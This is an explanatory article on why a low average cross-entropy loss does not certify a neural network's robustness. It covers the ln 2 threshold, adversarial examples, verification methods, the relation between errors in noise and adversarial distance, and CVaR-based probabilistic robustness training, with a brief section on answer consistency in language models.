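# Average training loss and certified robustness of neural networks

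## Training loss, small perturbations and certificates

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable numerical parameters that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a labelled example, small on average. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the network's answer at one particular input stays the same under every small alteration within stated limits. Networks with a very low average loss often change their answers under alterations too small for a person to notice.

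### Class probabilities and cross-entropy

Many networks are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. With scores z_1, …, z_C for C classes, class i gets

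p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class: L = −ln p_y, where y is the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct, 1.41 if the second is and 2.41 if the third is. The loss has no upper limit, because it tends to infinity as the probability of the correct class tends to zero. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to force the softmax to stay above some positive constant.

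Developers ultimately care about errors, but they train on cross-entropy because it gives a direction in which to improve. The error count (the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one) usually doesn't change when a parameter changes slightly, so it gives no such direction. A training program computes the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, on a small batch of examples. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This lowers the average training loss, the mean of L over the training inputs. Whether a small mean carries over to new inputs of the same kind is the problem of generalisation, which is separate from robustness because a network can do very well on new photographs and still fail on slightly altered ones.

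### The ln 2 threshold

A prediction is correct whenever its loss L is below ln 2, about 0.693. Since L = −ln p_y, a loss below ln 2 means that p_y > 1/2. The probabilities sum to 1, so every other class has a probability below 1/2, and the network predicts y. Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019) give this derivation in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*. *MaxMatch* (2022) contains the same fact as an inequality. One can write the loss as the logarithm of a sum with one term, exp(z_i − z_y), for each class. The term for the correct class is 1. If the network predicts a wrong class, that class scores at least as high as the correct one, so its term is at least 1 and the loss is at least ln 2.

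A loss above ln 2 does not always mean an error. With ten classes, a network might give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and spread the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other nine. The loss is then 0.92, but the prediction is still right. With C classes, a correct prediction needs a probability of at least 1/C, so a loss above ln C (2.30 for ten classes, 6.91 for a thousand) means an error. Between ln 2 and ln C, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is right.

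Each training input that the network gets wrong has a loss of at least ln 2, so the share of such inputs is at most the average training loss divided by ln 2. For example, an average loss of 0.05 allows at most 7.2% errors. This guarantee covers only the unaltered training inputs.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, in whichever direction increased the loss. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The loss was 0.55 on the original photograph, which is below the threshold, and at least 4.96 on the altered one,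 because the network now gave "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%.

An input like this is called an adversarial example. It is close to an input that the network gets right, but someone has chosen it so that the network gets it wrong. Proofs about such inputs need a definition of "close", so researchers fix a perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input that they assume an attacker can produce. The set is usually a ball, meaning all points within some radius of the original input, where a norm measures the size of the change. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square.

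The choice of norm matters for images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an l2 size of 1.0 could change one pixel by all 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one step gives a perturbation with an l-infinity size of 1/255, about 0.004, and an l2 size of 1.52. A change like the one in the panda example is therefore tiny in the l-infinity norm but larger than the paper's example in the l2 norm.

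Neither norm fully captures how similar two images look to a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the ball as a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. If the panda image is rotated by a few degrees, the result may lie far outside any small ball around the original, where the guarantee does not apply, even though a person would still call it a panda.

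The worst-case loss at an input is the largest loss at any point of the perturbation set S. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed that minimising the ordinary mean loss often leaves a network open to attack, so they set out to train networks by minimising the mean worst-case loss over inputs instead. They argued that if the loss is small at all allowed perturbations, no allowed attack can succeed. The ln 2 threshold makes "small" exact for each input. If the worst-case loss at an input is below ln 2, the network gives the right class at every point of S.

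### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that the prediction at one input stays the same throughout a stated perturbation set. The certified radius is the radius of the ball in which the proof holds. It can be smaller than the true robust radius, which is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, but never larger.

For a simple enough classifier, one can compute the worst-case loss and certified radius by hand. Suppose each input is two numbers and let s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, where a positive s means class A and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The input (3, 1) belongs to A and has a score of 8 and a loss of 0.0003. An attacker who can move this input by an l2 distance r lowers the score most by moving it straight toward the boundary between the classes. This reduces the score by 5r, since 5 is the length of the weight vector (3, 4), so the worst-case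 loss is ln(1 + e^(5r − 8)). The loss is 0.049 at r = 1 and exactly ln 2 at r = 1.6, where the score is zero. No shorter move can change the prediction, so 1.6 is a certified radius, and in this case it equals the true robust radius. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of r would lower both coordinates by r and the score by 7r, which reduces the radius to 8/7, or about 1.14.

Deep networks have no such formula. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) state the task as an optimisation problem: for each wrong class, find the minimum over the ball of the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. If all these minimum margins are positive, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly. This test on scores is sharper than the ln 2 test on the loss, because a network can classify a point correctly even when its loss there is above ln 2.

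A prediction can stay constant around an input and still be wrong. For example, a network that labels every input "panda" has a certificate of unlimited radius everywhere, including at photographs of gibbons.

### Failed attacks, sound methods and complete methods

An attack tests robustness by searching the perturbation set for a point that the network gets wrong, usually by increasing the loss. The loss at any point it finds is at most the maximum over the set, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas a proof of robustness needs an upper bound. Suppose the best attack on some input reaches a loss of 0.5, while a proof shows that the loss is at most 0.9 everywhere in the ball. The threshold lies between these two values, so the bounds don't establish whether the network is robust at that input. Lowering the upper bound to 0.6 would prove that it is, but running more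 attacks that reach at most 0.5 would not.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three attacks that succeeded every time, on networks with and without the defence. Even a very thorough search cannot rule out a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that attacks of the same type will do no better, but they conceded that isolated points with a much larger loss might still exist.

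A verification method, by contrast, tries to produce the proof. It is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some allowed perturbation changes. It is complete if it always decides, so that an adversarial example exists whenever it fails to certify a prediction. A certificate requires soundness but not completeness. Still, a sound method that is incomplete can be of very little use, since even a program that never certifies anything is sound.

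Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) recounts, so the time that any known algorithm takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed exact methods in 2019, none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the network's intermediate values). Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a certified radius within a constant fraction of the one that complete verification would give.

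Most methods for larger networks therefore give up completeness. Bound propagation, for instance, computes a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce over the ball. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in this set, the network is robust over the ball. Otherwise the method is inconclusive, because the outputs where the correct class does not score highest may be ones that no input in the ball produces.

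Some methods are sound only with high probability, such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing, the main example, also certifies a second classifier instead of the trained network itself. This classifier returns the class that the network predicts most often when random noise perturbs the input.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers one input. To score a whole classifier, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a method certifies the prediction at a stated radius. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share that the classifier gets right everywhere within that radius of the input. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Of 100 test images, a network might get 90 right, keep 83 of those right under the best available attack, be robust on 80 and have certificates for 65. Researchers want to know the robust accuracy,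 here 80%, but they usually don't for a large network.

The published gaps between certified and ordinary accuracy can be wide. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Some of the images in the gap have adversarial examples within the radius. Others may have none, but the proof fails to establish this. The number of images in each group cannot be worked out from the two percentages.

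### Three quantities and one question

Three different quantities can be called "the loss", and each can be small while another is large. In the table, L(x, y) is the cross-entropy at input x with correct label y.

| Quantity | Formula | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | mean of L(x_i, y_i) over i = 1, …, N | the input, across the training set |
| Smoothed loss | mean of L(x + η, y) over Gaussian noise η | random noise at one input |
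| Worst-case loss | maximum of L(x + δ, y) over perturbations δ that keep x + δ in S | the attacker's choice at one input |

The attacker can leave the input unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never below the ordinary loss at the same input. It can be much higher, as in the panda example. The smoothed loss can be above or below either of them. Gaussian noise covers the whole input space, so the smoothed loss includes points far outside the ball, which may be worse than any point inside it. It also gives zero weight to any single bad point within the ball.

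Of the three losses, only the worst-case loss certifies the trained network just by being below ln 2, but it is intractable to compute exactly for large networks. The other two are easy to estimate, the average training loss by averaging over the training examples and the smoothed loss by sampling. The question is which guarantees small values of these two losses imply, for which classifier, and under what conditions.

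## Why a low average loss says little about the worst case

Modern networks often reach a very small average training loss, and it is tempting to read this as evidence that they are robust. Spelled out for a single training input, the argument has four lines:

1. The average training loss is low.
2. So the loss at this input is low.
3. So the loss is low at every point of the perturbation set around this input.
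4. So the network gives the right class everywhere in the set.

If the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 at every neighbour of an input, the network classifies all of those neighbours correctly. A low average training loss doesn't guarantee this. A mean over many inputs can be small while the loss at one of them is huge, and even a low loss at an input puts no limit on the loss at its neighbours. Testing the neighbours with random noise doesn't provide that limit either, because it only gives another average, this time over perturbations.

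### The average over inputs

Suppose networks A and B share a training set of 100 inputs. Network A has a loss of 0.10 on every input. Network B has a loss of 0.01 on the first 99 inputs and 9.01 on the last. Each network's losses add up to 10, so both have an average training loss of 0.10. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 90% on every input and makes no mistakes. Network B gives it 99% on the first 99 inputs but about 0.01% on the last one, which it gets wrong.

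The mean does limit how many inputs can be this bad. Let m be the mean over N inputs, and suppose that k of them have a loss of t or more. These k inputs contribute at least kt to the total, and the others contribute at least zero, since cross-entropy is never negative. The total is Nm, so kt ≤ Nm, and therefore

k/N ≤ m/t.

This is Markov's inequality, and the earlier bound on training errors is the case t = ln 2. If the mean loss is 0.10, at most 14.4% of the inputs can have a loss of ln 2 or more, at most 10% a loss of 1 or more, and at most 1.1% a loss of 9.01 or more. Network B is close to the last of these limits, since one in 100 of its inputs has a loss of at least 9.01.

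The mean alone gives no sharper bound. If a tenth of the inputs have a loss of 1 and the rest have losses near zero, the mean is about 0.10 and the share with a loss of 1 is the full 10% that the inequality allows. The inequality also does not identify the high-loss inputs, which could be all the pictures of a class that makes up a tenth of the training set. At a loss of 1, the network gives the correct class a probability of 37%, so it may well misclassify every picture in that class.

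To rule out every training error, the mean loss over N training inputs would have to be below ln 2/N, because a single error adds at least ln 2 to the total. This threshold is 0.0069 for 100 inputs and 0.000014 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Computing the loss at a particular input avoids this problem and takes only one run of the network. For network B's last input, it would give the loss of 9.01. But even a tiny loss at an input doesn't show how the network handles altered versions of that input. Averages of other per-input quantities can also hide poor values at individual inputs, including the average certified radius, which is the mean certified radius over a test set.

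### The largest change near one input

Even a linear model shows that line 3 does not follow from line 2. Suppose the model has two classes and 3,072 input values, as many as a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, and every weight is 0.05. At some input, the margin (the correct class's score minus the other's) is 4, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−4)) = 0.018.

Now let an attacker change every value by up to 8/255, about 0.031. Since all the weights are positive, the most harmful choice is to lower every value by the full amount. This reduces the margin by

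3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 4.82.

The margin falls to −0.82, the prediction is wrong, and the loss rises to 1.18.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, each move raises or lowers the margin by about 0.0016, and most of these shifts cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is 0.0016 × √3,072, or about 0.09. To change the prediction, at least 2,811 of the 3,072 moves would have to go in the harmful direction, compared with an expected 1,536. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance of this is below 10^(−459). The loss averaged over all the random sign patterns is 0.0182, compared with 0.0181 at the unaltered input. No feasible amount of random testing would find a change that alters the prediction, although an attacker needs to change each value by only 6.7/255.

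Suppose every training input had a margin of 4 under this model. The average training loss would be 0.018 with no outliers, but no input would be robust at 8/255. If the weights were ten times smaller and the margins the same, the average training loss would still be 0.018, but the worst-case loss would be only 0.029 and every input would be robust. The two models differ in how fast the score can change as the input moves, and the loss at the input does not depend on that.

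Real networks can fail just as completely at this perturbation size. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack at 8/255. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, so it must also be zero. A network trained for robustness, among the best they examined, classified 71.07% of the test images correctly under the same kind of attack. They consider adversarial examples an unsolved problem after more than a decade of work.

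The proposed explanation is that the images the standard network confidently assigns to any one class fill so much of the input space that they pass close to almost every image, including images of other classes. They vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary in only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets of such images. This correlation is backed by a calculation for idealised ellipsoids, but it doesn't establish that high dimension causes the lack of robustness. The explanation is consistent with the fact that ordinary training barely constrains the network away from natural images.

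### Random noise and chosen perturbations

High accuracy on unaltered images does not guarantee high accuracy even under random noise. *PixelDefend* (2017) gives a simple counterexample, starting from a CIFAR-10 network with 92.0% accuracy on test images and 87.3% on randomly perturbed ones. The network is modified to return a random label whenever a separate model scores an image as too unnatural. This happens for only 175 of the 10,000 test images but for 9,874 of the perturbed ones. The modified classifier therefore gets about 90.6% of the clean images right and about 11% of the perturbed ones. The example is contrived, but it shows that this kind of failure can be undetectable from clean accuracy.

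Most trained networks tolerate random noise well, but the linear example shows why this is weak evidence that they resist attacks. The largest change in the margin in that example was √3,072, or about 55, times the typical random change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that, for linear classifiers in general, the random noise needed to change a prediction is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values.

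Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to classifiers with curved boundaries. The factor of √d still holds if the boundary curves gently enough that a large ball fits against it on either side at every point. They also found that an attacker who can move the input only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest adversarial change overall. When m is 1% of d, this factor is 10.

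In the linear example, the boundary is an l2 distance of 1.44 from the input. An attacker confined to about 31 random dimensions would need a change of about 14 to reach it. Along a single random direction, the distance is typically on the order of 80, more than the 55.4 between opposite corners of the space of images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The high dimension makes the model very tolerant of noise, but it also lets thousands of tiny coordinated changes add up.

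The literature uses "robustness" for both random and worst-case perturbations. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses it for a measure that, with high probability, indicates an upper bound on a network's mean squared error when its inputs receive perturbations of a given size. Measures like this, and probabilistic guarantees that tolerate a small share of failures, suit applications where the disturbances are random. An attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random and may find one that causes a rare failure.

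### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues at Google argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that if networks make any errors in random noise, adversarial examples should be no surprise. They began with a linear model, whose errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary.

Let D be the distance from a clean input to this boundary, and let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part has a standard deviation of σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds D, so μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for D gives the half-space formula,

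D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, D is 0.23. The number of dimensions affects only the length of the noise, which is typically σ√d. In three dimensions this length is 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy point. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 5.54, so an error rate of 1% on random perturbations of that length implies an error at a distance of 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

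Lowering the error rate in noise moves the boundary away very slowly. If the error rate in the same noise fell from 1% to one in a million, the formula would give a distance of 0.48 to the nearest error, which is about twice the previous distance but still less than a tenth of the typical noise length.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the image to increase the loss while staying within a set distance of the original. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training, others trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. Most results were close to what the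 formula predicts for a linear model. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

The fit can be loose for individual images. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any label found an error at 0.024. All the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error, since a search can miss closer ones.

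The half-space formula therefore describes a regularity in trained networks but does not certify their robustness. Suppose the only errors near a clean image lie in a ball of radius 0.01 whose nearest point is 0.02 from the image. In 3,072 dimensions, the chance that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 lands in the ball is below 10^(−7,000). The error rate in noise is practically zero, but an attacker has to move the image by only 0.02 to cause an error.

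### The isoperimetric bound

One of Ford and colleagues' results holds for any shape of decision boundary. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem about how close a random point must be to a set of given probability. When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to a clean input, the classifier gets some share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If μ is below 1/2, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality if the errors fill a half-space. If μ is 1/2 or more, the median distance is zero. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within about 0.23 of an error.

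The right-hand side is the half-space formula again, but the inequality applies to noisy inputs, not the clean one. Consider a classifier that is right at every point within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere else. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies fall outside this ball and are misclassified. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the centre, so it is only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, which makes it extremely robust, yet it was vulnerable in the example with the tiny ball, where noise hardly ever caused an error. The error rate in noise therefore does not determine how far the clean image is from the nearest error.

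The inequality also gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but a certificate requires a lower limit. The inequality can therefore prove that noisy images have errors nearby, but not that an image has none.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that all five of their networks were already close to the limit. For such networks, the only way to move errors much farther from noisy images is to make fewer errors in noise, which proved hard. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was an exception because it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

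A network's average performance on one kind of noise may not even carry over to a slightly different kind. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it under severe Gaussian noise. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on published noisy images that had been saved as compressed files. The changes from compression are hard for a person to see, and nobody chose them to fool the network.

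Theorems about clean inputs exist too, but they usually require exact knowledge of how the data are distributed. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves one for a synthetic dataset of points on spheres, relating any model's error rate on test points to the average distance to the nearest error. Three trained networks, one with 29 million parameters, came close to the largest average distance that their error rates allowed. Results like this all assume some test error, but *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points to other work in which the limit on robustness comes from how far apart the classes are and applies even to classifiers with no test error.

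### Later tests of the link with noise

Later experiments confirmed that a network's robustness looks very different under random noise than under attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, first looked for the smallest successful change to each image along the gradient of the loss. For each vulnerable image, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a ball whose radius was up to ten times the size of that change. The last column of the table gives the share of vulnerable images on which at least one of these perturbations succeeded.

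| Test images | Accuracy | Vulnerable to the attack | Changed by random noise at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 95.8% | 90.0% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), pairs of classes | 99.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 98.5% | 77.0% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 70.8% | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 66.5% | 97.1% | 1.4% |

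In the ImageNet rows, where each image has 150,528 values, nearly all the vulnerable images kept their classification under every random perturbation. Random noise twice the size of the attack changed the classification of only 0.17% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images.

Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε from an input. If one draws a point uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input, the chance that it lies across the boundary is at most

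½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

With d = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, this is about one in ten million. Over 2,000 draws, the chance of finding an error would be at most about 1 in 5,000, but on CIFAR-10 random noise found errors for 40.6% of the vulnerable images. Either the boundaries curve toward the images, or the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary because it tried only one direction per image. The flat-boundary model explains the large gap between noise and attacks, but it doesn't predict the exact rates.

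This is compatible with the findings of Ford and colleagues. In their example, the noise was 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and 1% of noisy copies were errors. If the noise were only ten times as long as that distance, the half-space formula would give an error rate of less than 2 in 100 million. An error found in moderate noise is therefore strong evidence that a much closer error exists, but finding no errors is weak evidence that there is no closer one.

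A network can fail under attack even after training on a very large amount of data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on about 66 million computer-generated drawings of curves, without repeating any, to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program supplied the correct labels. The network got 98.75% of new drawings right, but its accuracy fell to 12.86% under attack with an l2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see. When the attack instead changed the shape of the curve, so that the result was still a drawing of the kind the network had trained on, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The successful pixel attacks used images that the generating process would almost never produce, and such images contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

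Training on noisy images gives these points some weight, but evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in robustness. In tests on CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found no significant gain and a large loss of accuracy. Kindermans and Staats found that noise training raised accuracy under the same attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. Their training set of drawings was about 55 times as large as ImageNet's and had more reliable labels. When they doubled the width and height of the drawings, and doubled the attack budget to match, accuracy under attack after noise training was 88.52%. They expected the benefit to shrink further as the dimension grows.

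### Consistency in language models

Averages hide failures in large language models in a similar way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which may differ in names or clause order. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question and computed both the usual single-try accuracy and the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, would all be correct.

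The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and consistently right on 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7% and 18.6%. The gap between the first two models is 6.6 percentage points on single tries, but 29.4 points when every answer has to be right.

How far the score falls depends on how the errors are spread. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because most of its errors fall on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. As with networks A and B, the mean doesn't determine whether the errors are spread out or concentrated. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three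 together accounted for 11.

This benchmark measures consistency, not adversarial robustness. The researchers wrote the variants in advance and did not search for wordings that would defeat the model under test, as an attacker would. A certificate would have to cover every wording in a stated set, not just four. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong, so the questions are not a random sample of everyday use. The scores therefore don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, let alone the worst case.

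## Guarantees that hold for most perturbations

An average over random perturbations can bound how common errors are, but it cannot rule them out. Some researchers therefore only require the network to classify most of the perturbation set correctly, which is weaker than worst-case robustness. Defining "most" requires a probability distribution over the set, usually the uniform one. The failure rate q at an input is the probability that a perturbation drawn from this distribution makes the network's answer wrong. The network is probabilistically robust at that input, with tolerance ρ, if q ≤ ρ. With ρ = 0.01, it has to be right on at least 99% of the perturbations.

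Setting ρ = 0 almost recovers worst-case robustness. A single bad point has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so q could be zero even though an error exists. This hardly matters for a network whose scores vary continuously, because if a wrong class scores strictly higher at one point, it also does so in a small region around it, which has positive probability. The mean loss under noise is at the other extreme and does not involve ρ.

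### What a low loss under noise implies

Let m be the mean cross-entropy loss at one input under the chosen noise. Every error has a loss of at least ln 2, so Markov's inequality, applied this time to the perturbations of one input, gives

q ≤ m / ln 2.

This guarantee applies to the trained network itself. A mean loss of 0.005 limits the failure rate to 0.72%. A tolerance of 0.01 requires a mean loss of at most 0.0069, and a tolerance of 0.001 requires at most 0.00069. The bound can be loose. If a network fails on one perturbation in 1,000 with a loss of 20, its mean loss is at least 0.02, and the bound then gives only q ≤ 2.9%.

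Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove the same bound with the smallest loss at any error in place of ln 2. Their version also includes an entropy, a divergence between two distributions and a normalising constant, but these terms cancel when written out.

A developer who trains on noisy copies usually sees only M, the average of m over the whole training set. Applying Markov's inequality a second time shows that the share of inputs with a failure rate above ρ is at most M/(ρ ln 2). If M is 0.001 and ρ is 0.01, this share is at most 14.4%. If M is 0.01 with the same ρ, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

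### Training on the tail of the losses

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduces a training objective that averages a quantile of the loss over the inputs. The quantile at each input is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. If the quantile is below ln 2, the failure rate at that input is at most ρ.

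Suppose the loss at some input is 0.1 on 98% of the perturbations and 5 on the other 2%. The mean is 0.198 and the maximum is 5. The quantile is 0.1 for ρ = 0.05, which excludes the worst 5% of perturbations, and 5 for ρ = 0.01, which excludes only the worst 1%. At ρ = 1/2 the quantile is the median loss, here 0.1. Robey and colleagues state that it equals the mean if the noise is symmetric, but that isn't true in general, because symmetric noise does not make the losses symmetric.

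Quantiles are awkward to minimise, so the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from portfolio theory, is used instead. It is the mean of the worst fraction ρ of the losses. In the example with ρ = 0.05, the worst 5% of losses are 2% at 5 and 3% at 0.1, so the CVaR is 2.06. The CVaR is never below the quantile, so a CVaR below ln 2 also guarantees q ≤ ρ. The converse is false. In the example, the failure rate of 2% is within the tolerance, but the CVaR is well above ln 2.

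The training algorithm relies on the identity

CVaR = minimum over α of α + (1/ρ) × mean of max(loss − α, 0).

For each image, the program draws 20 random perturbations and computes their losses. It raises the threshold α if more than a share ρ of the losses lie above it, lowers α otherwise, and repeats this several times with new draws. Then it adjusts the network to reduce how far losses exceed α. Perturbations with losses below α do not affect this update. Finding α is a convex problem for any network, unlike finding the worst perturbation.

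The ρ used in training turned out to be only weakly linked to the ρ in the guarantee. The worst 1% of 20 draws is a fifth of one draw, and Robey and colleagues suspect that small values of ρ made training unstable. They chose the training ρ by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, although a value above 1 cannot be a fraction of the perturbations. They found that larger values tended to give more probabilistic robustness.

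They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with uniform noise in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others. The table compares it with ordinary training and adversarial training, which trains on perturbations that an attack finds. The attack in the last column is projected gradient descent.

| Test images | Training | Right on unaltered images | Right on at least 99% of random perturbations | Right under attack |
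|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.44% | 89.42% | 2.72% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.19% | 83.82% | 44.89% |
| SVHN | CVaR | 95.00% | 91.74% | 3.11% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.37% | 96.66% | 0.01% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.16% | 98.34% | 94.45% |
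| MNIST | CVaR | 99.32% | 98.54% | 26.03% |

CVaR training achieved its aim. On CIFAR-10 it beat the best of the other methods by 5.65 points in the fourth column, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy under attack. The most striking results are on MNIST, where the last two networks differ by 0.2 points under random perturbations and by 68 points under attack.

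The figures in the fourth column are estimates from 100 random draws per image, not certificates. An image with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the tolerance, passes this test about 40% of the time.

### Why the weaker demand is cheap

Robey and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the perturbation set is an l2 ball of radius ε. For the best linear classifier, full robustness lowers accuracy by an amount that does not shrink as the number of dimensions d grows, but for any ρ above zero the reduction shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

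A flat boundary cuts off a share ρ of the ball of radius ε if its distance from the centre is about ε Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d, which is similar to the half-space formula for Gaussian noise. With 3,072 dimensions, this distance is 0.042ε for ρ = 0.01 and still only 0.086ε for ρ = one in a million. At ρ = 0.01, the classifier loses little accuracy because it has to keep the boundary only about 4% of the radius away, but an attacker then needs a perturbation only about 4% of the maximum allowed size to cross it.

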